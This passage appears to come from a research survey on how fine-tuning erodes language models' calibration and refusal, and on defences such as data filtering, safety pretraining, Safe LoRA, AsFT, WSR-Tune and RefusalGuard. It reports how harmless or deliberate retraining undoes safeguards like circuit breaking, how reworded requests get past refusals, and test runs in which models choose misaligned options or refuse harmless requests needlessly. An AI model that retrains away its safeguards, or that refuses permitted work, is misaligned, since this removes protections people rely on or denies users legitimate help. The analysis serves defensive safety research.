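Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the loss. If a model is 95% confident in the meaning of its answers and right 72% of the time, lowering its confidence to 72% would cut the average loss on whether the answer is right from 0.88 to 0.59. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They then argue, without a full proof, that pretraining finds such easy improvements if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

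When a model reasons step by step, it usually can't predict its answer in advance. As the theory predicts, pretrained models became miscalibrated when they reasoned through maths problems. On grade-school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of samples. The researchers also trained small LoRA adapters to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose adapters predicted this distribution well were better calibrated.

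### Ordinary fine-tuning of an aligned model

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (May 2026), Prashant, Zhu and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects a model's stated confidence. They fine-tuned the aligned Qwen3-4B on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician, or facts about invented authors. The model then answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100.

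Their method, FINCH, uses a smaller learning rate when the training loss L is high:

learning rate = κ / √L

where κ is a constant. The reasoning is that one update can change the model's old predictions by at most roughly the learning rate times the length of the gradient, and that this length is at most proportional to √L. Dividing by √L therefore keeps the limit the same throughout training. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which already rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the theory explains the results only loosely.

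The table gives the rise in the Brier score, in hundredths.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | 14.7 | 14.9 | 9.1 |
| Chemistry | 1.4 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Galician | 6.2 | 12.7 | 3.3 |

Stated confidence became less reliable in all nine cases. FINCH preserved calibration better than ordinary fine-tuning on two datasets and worse on chemistry, and its models learned the new tasks about as well or better. Some other methods raised the Brier score less on the invented authors, but their models learned much less about those authors.

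Part of the rise in Brier score may come from lost knowledge rather than higher confidence. Suppose the model always states 90% confidence and a fraction a of its answers are correct. Its Brier score is then 0.81 − 0.8a. After training on the invented authors, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.6 with FINCH. These drops alone would raise the Brier score by 0.111 and 0.021. If that is roughly what happened, FINCH helped mainly by keeping the model's answers correct and did little to lower its stated confidence.

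Fine-tuning can also change which answers a model is most confident about. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how well twelve confidence measures pick out poor answers across six models and three tasks. Fine-tuning made the measure worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104.

This near-even split may be an artifact of how entropy was scored. When one model was trained to answer questions, the score changed by +0.626 for average token probability and by −0.638 for average token entropy, and most other results mirror each other in the same way. High entropy means low confidence, so the two changes should have the same sign if the researchers reversed the entropy scores. If they did not, the same improvement counts as better in one row and worse in another, and the split will be close to even whatever fine-tuning does. Token probability alone still changed in both directions,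 by −0.47 to +0.63, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning preserved the order of the confidence scores and that a new temperature will be enough to restore calibration.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA's effect on calibration is as inconsistent as its effect on refusal. He et al. compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, adapters and *prefix tuning*, a method related to prompt tuning that adds trained numbers inside every attention layer. Each figure is the average ECE over five runs.

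| Trained on | Tested on | Full | Adapters | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Same kind | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| | Other sources (MNLI) | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Duplicate questions | Same kind | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| | Twitter messages | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Sentence completion | Same kind | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
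| | Other sources | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.058 |

LoRA was better calibrated than full fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons, but its accuracy on the same kind of data was 2 to 4 points lower each time. Some of its better calibration may come from having learned less.

*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for RoBERTa on SNLI. The ECE was 0.018 with full fine-tuning and about 0.15 with LoRA at each of two ranks. The LoRA models' average confidence was 76% and 80%. If they were about as accurate as He and colleagues' LoRA model, which was right 90% of the time on the same dataset, they were underconfident. The results come from a single seed, and too little training could explain them.

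*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) also found that the better method depends on the task. On one dataset of questions and passages, LoRA halved RoBERTa's ECE from 0.072 to 0.036. On film reviews, full fine-tuning had a lower ECE than LoRA, 0.035 compared with 0.046, but the difference was smaller than the variation between full fine-tuning runs.

There is less evidence for current chatbots. LoRA made stated confidence less reliable than full fine-tuning did on all three of Prashant and colleagues' datasets, though the difference was negligible on the one about invented authors. But they tried LoRA only at learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues found that models lost much more of their tendency to refuse at 0.0002 than at 0.00002, so a lower rate might also have preserved calibration better.

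*Bayesian* versions of LoRA try to improve calibration directly. They learn a range of plausible values for the adapter's weights, draw several sets, and average the predictions. If four sets give an answer probabilities of 99%, 95%, 60% and 40%, the average is 73.5%. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging lowers confidence most where the sets disagree, so it can also improve how answers are ranked by confidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares its own method with another, C-LoRA, on Llama-2-7B. Bayesian-LoRA had the lower ECE on two of six reasoning tests and C-LoRA on the other four, but C-LoRA averaged ten sets of weights and Bayesian-LoRA only four. Averaging also takes more computation per answer, since the model has to run once for each set.

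### Why calibration can drift while refusal holds

A refusal test usually records only whether the model refused, while calibration depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies all of a model's log-odds by 2.5, the reverse of the temperature repair. Answers that had 72% confidence, and were right 72% of the time, now have 91% confidence, so the model's calibration is much worse. A refusal that led a harmful answer by 90% to 10% now leads by 99.6% to 0.4%, so the model refuses the same requests if it always picks the most probable token, and refuses slightly more often if it samples.

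Conversely, fine-tuning can weaken refusals without harming calibration. For example, it could lower the probability of refusing harmful requests from 90% to 40% and leave the probabilities on factual questions unchanged. The model would then comply with those requests and still be well calibrated on a test such as MMLU.

This contrast is an inference from how researchers score the two properties. Prashant and colleagues did not test refusal, and Guo and colleagues did not measure calibration. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing the contrast by mixing pretrained and aligned models. As the mixture moved toward the aligned model, calibration error rose almost steadily, while the ToxiGen score for hateful language jumped near the aligned end. But ToxiGen does not measure refusal, and they did not fine-tune the models for an ordinary task. A direct test would fine-tune an aligned model on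 harmless data and, at every checkpoint, record its ECE, its refusal rate and the probability it gives to refusing. If the inference is right, the ECE and the probability of refusing should often change well before the refusal rate does.

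## Safety built in during pretraining compared with safety added afterwards

Calibration comes largely from pretraining, but alignment and fine-tuning can both damage it, so properties learned in pretraining don't always last. Several research groups have still tried to make safety last longer by moving it into pretraining, and the results depend on what they tried to build in. Keeping a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data leaves the model without the knowledge to do harm with it, whereas refusals trained in at the end leave that knowledge in place and change only what the model does with it. Including many examples of good conduct in the pretraining data may make the model more inclined to behave well.

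### Knowledge the model never acquired

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter searched for about 6,000 terms. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to put back documents that only looked hazardous, and removed 5.0% from the final stage.

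The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, after dropping the many questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the margin over guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

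The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, and the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not rise. They also tested *circuit breaking*, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking had lowered the scores about as much as filtering had, but the same harmless fine-tuning quickly undid it. This makes sense, because articles on other subjects can't supply missing facts but can disturb a mechanism that hides them. Fine-tuning on legitimate medical or biological texts might restore some of the missing knowledge, but this experiment didn't test that.

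Deliberate retraining on the subject that was filtered out is a harder test. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining did. But filtering only makes the knowledge harder to acquire. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining could restore almost all of the ability that filtering had removed.

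The effect of model size is unclear, and the evidence comes only from deliberate retraining. In the protein models (8 million to 3 billion weights), restoring the ability took more computation in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found no such increase for filtering in language models with up to a billion weights. When they also trained the models during pretraining to predict medical text badly, undoing the effect took 3 times as much retraining as it did with filtering alone in the smallest model, and 20 times as much in the largest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering's advantage over a safeguard added later grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion weights.

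The choice of test matters at least as much as model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone stopped working after about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. They measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers, which it can get better at by learning their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked questions about specific facts.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, so a developer who connects such a model to a search tool may give it access to the information the filter removed. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the passages, but it is also the safeguard that harmless fine-tuning undid.

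Filtering harmful knowledge out of the pretraining data does not make a model refuse harmful requests. A chatbot trained on filtered data could agree to a harmful request and answer it badly, and a judge scoring willingness to comply would count that response as unsafe.

### Teaching conduct during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to shape a model's conduct during pretraining. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the same web data, gave them all similar instruction and safety training, and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K maths problems. The table gives the attack success rate after this harmless fine-tuning.

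| Pretraining data | ASR after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With milder harmful documents rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags on harmful text added | 8.4% |

The paper describes all the models' rates as near zero before the maths training. But it also reports that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies a starting rate of about 10%.

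Removing harmful text did not make refusal more durable, and may have made it slightly less so. O'Brien and colleagues retested a filtered model from this project and found it only slightly more resistant to deliberate retraining than an unfiltered one. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for a general willingness to comply, which needs no special knowledge. Maini and colleagues argue that a model has to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

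The tag in the last row of the table is a special token inserted into harmful documents that the model learns to predict. The 8.4% appears to depend on SafeBeam, a method that keeps several possible continuations of an answer and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Someone who downloads the weights and generates text in the ordinary way would not get this protection. The 20.0% from changing the data alone is therefore the better estimate of what pretraining built into the model's usual behavior. That is about half the standard model's rate, but still one in five harmful requests.

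The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of introducing the tags earlier from the effect of training on more tagged text. After maths training, the rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction training and about 8% when they also used them in pretraining, but the second model had seen far more tagged text.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of safety data and the same size of model, but began adding the data at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. They also measured safety after harmless training on GSM8K. Adding the data from the start worked best with SafeBeam, while waiting until 20% worked best with ordinary generation. The paper is less consistent about the second-best starting point, since the abstract favors 20% to 60%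 while a figure caption favors 0% or 20%.

An earlier start means more safety data, but the immediate start didn't win both times, so the amount of data can't be all that matters. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before safety data can teach it more than shallow rules. Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar when they suppressed medical knowledge, since suppression that began later in pretraining took more retraining to undo. An early start did help Sam and colleagues' models separate harmful text from safe text more cleanly in their internal states. The routing explanation of lost refusal predicts that this separation isn't enough, because a model can recognize harm and still comply.

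### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Pretraining data also contain a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. They tested the models on 4,174 such choices, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

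On questions related to the synthetic documents, the standard model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved systems reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. On questions with no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved systems reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. Filtering out most text about AI helped less, reducing the rate to 31% on the related questions and 22% on the others.

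All the models then went through the same supervised training and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model still chose badly 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. But the harm from the bad examples did not last, as the model trained on them started out worse than the standard model and ended up better.

Tice and colleagues also tested their finished models after benign fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, about 700 updates. The models generally kept the rates they had before this training. This is the most direct evidence that a disposition from pretraining can survive benign fine-tuning, but the test was mild. The questions came from the models' pretraining data and the programs from their instruction training, so the models had little new to learn. The researchers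 plotted the results without giving exact figures, and they did not measure refusals.

The good examples didn't need to be present throughout pretraining. When 500 million tokens of them were added in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after the supervised training and DPO, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many were spread over the whole run. Adding good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment after training on bad examples from a narrow domain. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one similar project in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear after training in step-by-step reasoning.

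### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a general reason to expect safety built in during pretraining to last better than safety added afterwards. They argue that language models are *elastic*, meaning that a pretrained model resists alignment and an aligned model tends to return towards its pretrained behavior after further training.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives a passage a probability of 1/8, an ideal code based on that model can store the passage in log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by giving priority to the largest dataset, and the pretraining dataset is far larger than the alignment dataset. They conclude that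 training on new data worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to its size.

A simplified calculation shows where such a law could come from. Suppose a model divides a fixed capacity between datasets of N₁ and N₂ examples, and its average error on a dataset is e^(−c) if it devotes capacity c to it. The total error is smallest when shifting a little capacity from one dataset to the other makes no difference, which happens when

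N₁ × error₁ = N₂ × error₂

With a million pretraining examples and a thousand alignment examples, the pretraining error might be 0.0001 and the alignment error 0.1. If new data take up some of the model's capacity and both errors double, the pretraining error rises by 0.0001 and the alignment error by 0.1, a thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

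The weakness of the argument is that it assumes a model trained on all the datasets together. Developers train in stages, and during fine-tuning the pretraining data are no longer there to compete for capacity. If size decided everything, alignment would hardly work in the first place. Where the two datasets in the example gave different answers to the same prompt, a model trained on both would follow the larger one 99.9% of the time. (The theorem also has a sign problem. With the paper's definition of its measure, it literally states that new data *improve* compression of the old.)

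### What the elasticity experiments tested

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints as they fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary and safety data. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Going back produced a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. But even a perfect model has some loss on varied text, so if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, that could explain the lower loss without any tendency to return to earlier behavior.

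The test for rebound used Llama 2 and Gemma models, trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off, and the initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Tests with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

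These experiments deliberately reversed earlier training, so they don't show that harmless data would have the same effect. It is also hard to tell from them whether the model was returning to its pretrained behavior or learning from the new examples, since either would make it less safe. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds evidence that the return is incomplete. After reverse training returned a model's behavior to its original score, the model still assigned the earlier training texts a higher probability than it had at first, and generally more so after longer training. The paper describes this as compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining doesn't explain it on its own.

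Experiments with harmless data give limited support to elasticity, the idea that fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to its pretrained behavior. Bach and colleagues use it to explain why harmless examples with large gradients damaged refusal most, arguing that these examples strain alignment most and so trigger the return. But large gradients also change the weights more, which could damage refusal without any such tendency. Elasticity also predicts the steep early decline in safety that Qi and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless summaries, but so does their own explanation, which is based on the first few words of an answer.

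Other results count against the idea that deeper alignment rebounds faster toward pretrained behavior. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues' models with 10,000 extra safety examples had lost less refusal than those with 256 in all four comparisons. Tice and colleagues looked for a return to pretrained behavior during their harmless fine-tuning and found none, although their standard model had become better behaved after pretraining and so could have reverted.

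## Methods for keeping refusal, read as tests of the explanations

Each explanation of lost refusal suggests a remedy, and trying the remedy tests the explanation. For example, if movement in certain directions causes the loss, blocking those directions should preserve refusal. The result supports the explanation only if the model still learns its task about as well as usual. The remedy should also work better than an equal amount of restraint applied elsewhere, because any strong enough restraint will preserve refusal by keeping the model close to where it started.

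### Projecting updates towards the alignment directions

Safe LoRA assumes that the difference in weights between an aligned model and its pretrained version shows where safety is located. The developer first fine-tunes with LoRA as usual. For each layer, Safe LoRA then computes a projection of the update, which keeps only the part within the directions alignment changed. If the cosine similarity between the update and its projection is below a chosen threshold, the projection replaces the update.

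SaLoRA, the method of Li, Si and colleagues, intervenes during training. It uses safety examples to find the main directions of each layer's output, written as the columns of a matrix U, and prevents the adapter from changing the output along them:

W′ = W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compared these methods with several others on Qwen-3.5-4B. They were promoting their own method, but had no stake in how the others ranked. After giving the model extra safety training, they trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs, using three seeds. Between 5% and 50% of the examples were harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmless fine-tuning. The harmfulness score is the share of 700 harmful requests whose answers a classifier flagged, and accuracy is measured on GSM8K maths problems.

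| Method | Harmfulness, 5% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 5% | Harmfulness, 50% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 47.0% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SaLoRA | 46.9% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.4% | 14.7% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 36.7% | 15.3% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 62.3% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
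| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 38.6% | 39.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Safe LoRA kept harmfulness almost at its original level, but the model did not improve at maths. Its accuracy was 17.0% before fine-tuning and 13.5% after, a difference of only seven answers on the 200 test questions.

Discarding the adapter would give the same harmfulness score and a slightly higher maths score. Every explanation predicts that an unchanged model will still refuse, so safety kept in this way doesn't favor one over another. A high score on an easy task can hide how little the model gained from fine-tuning. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the model scored 95.2% with Safe LoRA, but it had scored 94.0% before fine-tuning.

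SaLoRA learned the task but did not protect the model. Entesari and Fazlyab describe their version of SaLoRA as removing a safety direction from the gradient. This is simpler than the projection in the formula, so this result alone would be weak evidence against the method.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* provides a second comparison, this time after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless maths problems. It averages the attack success rate over plainly worded harmful requests and three sets reworded to get past refusals. Ordinary LoRA had an attack success rate of 25.9% and a maths accuracy of 36.2%. SaLoRA again learned the task, with an accuracy of 38.7%, but gave no protection, with an attack success rate of 30.8%. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate to 8.3% and still reached 31.1% on maths.

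Safe LoRA may have allowed learning in this comparison because its threshold was 0.3, compared with 0.5 in Entesari and Fazlyab's. A higher threshold replaces the updates of more layers. Some protection with a moderate loss of learning doesn't show that the alignment directions are special. Ponkshe and colleagues found that these directions contain about as much of an update as random ones do, so projecting onto them probably removes most of a layer's update. Safe LoRA would then resemble merging the model back towards its starting point, one layer at a time. A good control would shrink the same layers' updates by the same amount without changing their direction.

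Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) found that SaLoRA protected refusal in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. After training on Dolly, Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses to 25.5% of AdvBench requests with ordinary LoRA and 8.1% with SaLoRA, at the same task loss. However, they built SaLoRA's projection from 138 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 382, so the method may protect mainly against requests like those used to build it.

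### Penalizing movement out of a narrow basin

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the safety basin, whereas AsFT tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. According to *AsFT*, the basin is long in the direction d from the unaligned model's weights to the aligned model's, and narrow across it. Llama 2 tolerated a movement about 13 times as large along d as along a direction produced by harmful training. AsFT therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

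loss = task loss + λ‖part of ΔW perpendicular to d‖²

The difficulty is that almost all of an update is perpendicular to d. The average cosine between d and the updates from harmful training was 0.00063. Squaring this gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along d, which is about 0.00004%. If d is a single direction, the penalty is therefore almost exactly λ‖ΔW‖², an ordinary penalty on moving any distance in any direction. (If d is instead a square matrix of full rank, the paper's projection formula leaves nothing perpendicular to it, and the penalty is always zero.)

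The paper presents the small cosine as evidence that d is special, because the random directions it tested had a larger one, 0.0085. But by Peng and colleagues' formula, random directions should have a typical cosine of about 0.0002 even within a single 4096 × 4096 matrix. The harmful updates are therefore no closer to perpendicular to d than random directions would be.

This also changes how to interpret AsFT's main ablation, in which penalizing the part of the update perpendicular to d reduced harmful answers but penalizing the part along d did not. Almost none of the update lies along d, so penalizing that part would do little whatever the shape of the basin. A plain penalty on the length of the update would be a better control.

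If AsFT mainly limits how far the weights move, a strong penalty should also prevent learning, and it often does. In Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, AsFT's maths accuracy stayed below the starting model's. Llama 2 fine-tuned on harmless maths data reached 19.7% accuracy with AsFT, compared with 36.2% with ordinary LoRA. Qwen 2.5 learned the task with AsFT, but its attack success rate was 3.7%, slightly above ordinary LoRA's 3.1%.

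AsFT's experiment with purely harmless data can't settle the question, because ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage. After training on news classification, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT. The method can clearly keep a model safe, but it probably does so by keeping the weights close to their starting values.

### Re-expressing the weights before training

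Freezing the weights most important for refusal did little to protect it in Wei and colleagues' experiments, possibly because refusal depends on combinations of weights. Suppose harmful requests always send the inputs (1, 1) to a unit with weights w₁ and w₂, so refusal depends on w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ doesn't help, because training can still change the sum by changing w₂. But if a developer describes the same unit by s = w₁ + w₂ and t = w₁ − w₂, they can freeze s and let training change t.

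WSR-Tune, the method in the paper on reparameterization, does this for whole matrices:

1. It runs harmful requests with safe refusals through the model and records the inputs to each weight matrix W.
2. It makes the main directions of those inputs the columns of a matrix U and computes W̃ = WU. Because U only rotates the coordinates, the model behaves exactly as before.
3. It measures how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on each entry of W̃, and freezes the top 10% in each matrix.
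4. It trains the remaining entries on the new task.

The results below are for full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless maths problems. Attack success rates are again averages over plain and reworded requests. The rate on plain requests was 0% even after ordinary fine-tuning, so the test measures how reliably the model still refuses when requests are misleadingly worded.

| Training | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy |
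|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| 10% frozen, ordinary coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| 10% frozen, after re-expression | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Freezing important weights in their ordinary coordinates accounts for 11.6 points of the 13.9-point reduction. Re-expressing the weights in different coordinates adds only 2.3 points and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. These runs used one seed, and other results suggest that a difference this small may be unreliable. Rotating the output side of the matrices as well, which adds no information about safety, raised the rate from 6.9% to between 8.2% and 8.4%. Freezing 30% of the entries gave a rate of 8.1%, worse than freezing 1%.

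An experiment on another safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B gives stronger support. The rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen in ordinary coordinates, and 14.7% with 10% frozen after re-expression. Freezing half the weights in ordinary coordinates lowered it to 18.4%, which is still higher than freezing 10% after re-expression. The paper doesn't report task scores for these results, so the models may not have learned the task equally well.

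Re-expression made the protection more selective but did not separate safety from maths. After re-expression, the frozen directions carried 53% of the strength of the model's internal signals on safety examples and 36% on maths problems, compared with 32% and 29% in ordinary coordinates. This fits the view that refusal depends on sensitive directions that other abilities share, and it agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues' case against a separable safety subspace.

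### Holding internal states steady

If fine-tuning breaks refusal by disturbing the internal signals that produce it, keeping those signals steady should preserve it. *RefusalGuard* tests this by freezing all the model's weights and training small edits to its internal states. It first finds a few directions in the aligned model's states that control refusal. During training on the new task, it adds a penalty on the part of each edit that lies in those directions:

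penalty = λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here h is the original state, h̃ is the edited one, and P keeps only the part in the refusal directions.

The penalty is calculated on task examples, but it can also affect harmful requests because every edit at a given layer is a combination of the same few trained directions, whatever the input. If the penalty makes those directions perpendicular to the refusal directions, the edits can't move any state along the refusal directions, even on a harmful request.

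Varying λ gives a fairly clean test because the kind of edit stays the same. In Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 41% without the penalty, 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, which matched the rate before training. The task score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749. The paper does not specify the training data for this ablation. A comparison that penalizes an equal number of other directions would also be needed to show that the refusal directions matter, and not just that smaller edits do less damage.

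After training on harmless maths problems, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate on AdvBench of 3.5% with RefusalGuard and 36.0% with LoRA. Its accuracy was 79.3% with RefusalGuard and 81.0% with LoRA. Results were similar after training on medical questions and general instructions.

How much RefusalGuard helps depends on which safety score is right. Its model reportedly refused 96.5% of the AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its responses received the highest or nearly the highest harm rating, so at least a fifth must have counted as both refusals and severely harmful. With LoRA, 42% of responses were rated that harmful, so the improvement by this measure is much smaller than the attack success rates suggest.

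These experiments support an explanation based on internal signals, but the results don't fully match Guo and colleagues' finding that refusal fails near the output. In the experiments, which measured five layers from layer 8 to layer 24, unpenalized training disturbed the refusal directions most at layer 16.

### Restoring refusal along flat directions

Bach and colleagues repair a model after fine-tuning. They collect harmless examples to preserve and harmful examples to make less likely, and then change the weights by

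Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient that raises the loss on the harmful examples and H is the curvature of the loss on the harmless ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step small in directions where a change would damage the task and larger where the task loss is flat.

Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and g is 1 in both. The formula gives a step of 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second. This step raises the task loss about one twenty-fifth as much as a step along g that has the same effect on the harmful examples. In practice, Bach and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ and change only the LoRA parameters.

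The table gives harmful response rates on AdvBench after LoRA training on Dolly.

| Model | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24.7% | Not reported | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restoration preserved most of what the models had learned during fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's loss on Dolly was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 1.2 after fine-tuning and 1.3 after restoration.

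Bach and colleagues explain this success by arguing that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content intact. In Llama 3 8B, losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995, compared with 0.55 for Dolly examples. But shifting every loss by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation. If three harmful answers had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 3, 4 and 5 after it, the correlation would be 1, although the model had become far more likely to give those answers.

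The repair would probably work even if this explanation were wrong, because it trains the model directly against harmful examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with ten ordinary safety examples, without using curvature. Testing the explanation requires comparing the curvature-weighted step with a plain gradient step on the same examples, at the same task loss. Outperforming Safe LoRA or SaLoRA doesn't show whether the curvature weighting helps.

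The restored refusals were also less robust than the originals. In a test that forced answers to begin with words other than a refusal, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time after restoration, compared with 47.4% before fine-tuning and 78.4% after ordinary LoRA.

### Mixing safety examples into the training data

The simplest way to preserve refusal is to add harmful requests with safe refusals to the task data. This needs no theory about weights or internal states, so it is a useful baseline for every method that uses safety examples. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* added safety examples equal to 10% of the task data during full fine-tuning.

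| Model | Task | ASR, ordinary | ASR, mixed | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 20.8% | 13.6% | 41.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 10.0% | 5.8% | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harder maths | 9.3% | 6.2% | 12.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 3.6% | 6.7% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 5.4% | 8.5% | 69.8% | 70.9% |

Mixing helped the Llama models, usually without hurting accuracy, but Qwen and Gemma became slightly less safe. WSR-Tune did better than mixing on all five models, which is stronger evidence for it than a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Combining the two on Llama 2 7B lowered the mixed-data rate from 13.6% to 9.5%. AsFT did not beat mixing in its own harmless-data experiment, where both gave 1.6% unsafe answers and mixing had slightly higher task accuracy.

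The main risk of mixing is needless refusals. If the refusals in the training data only follow requests about poisons or weapons, the model may learn to refuse whenever those words appear, including in a question about storing cleaning products safely. Even a small rise matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and mixing prevents 7% of harmful answers but causes the model to refuse another 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, mixing would prevent 7 harmful answers and cause 999 needless refusals.

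These comparisons measured harmful answers and task accuracy, but not refusals of harmless requests, so the full loss of usefulness is unknown. Tests of the other methods have the same gap. Freezing refusal-related weights or training against harmful examples could also make a model too cautious, and a maths test would not detect that.

### Restraining outputs on harmful requests

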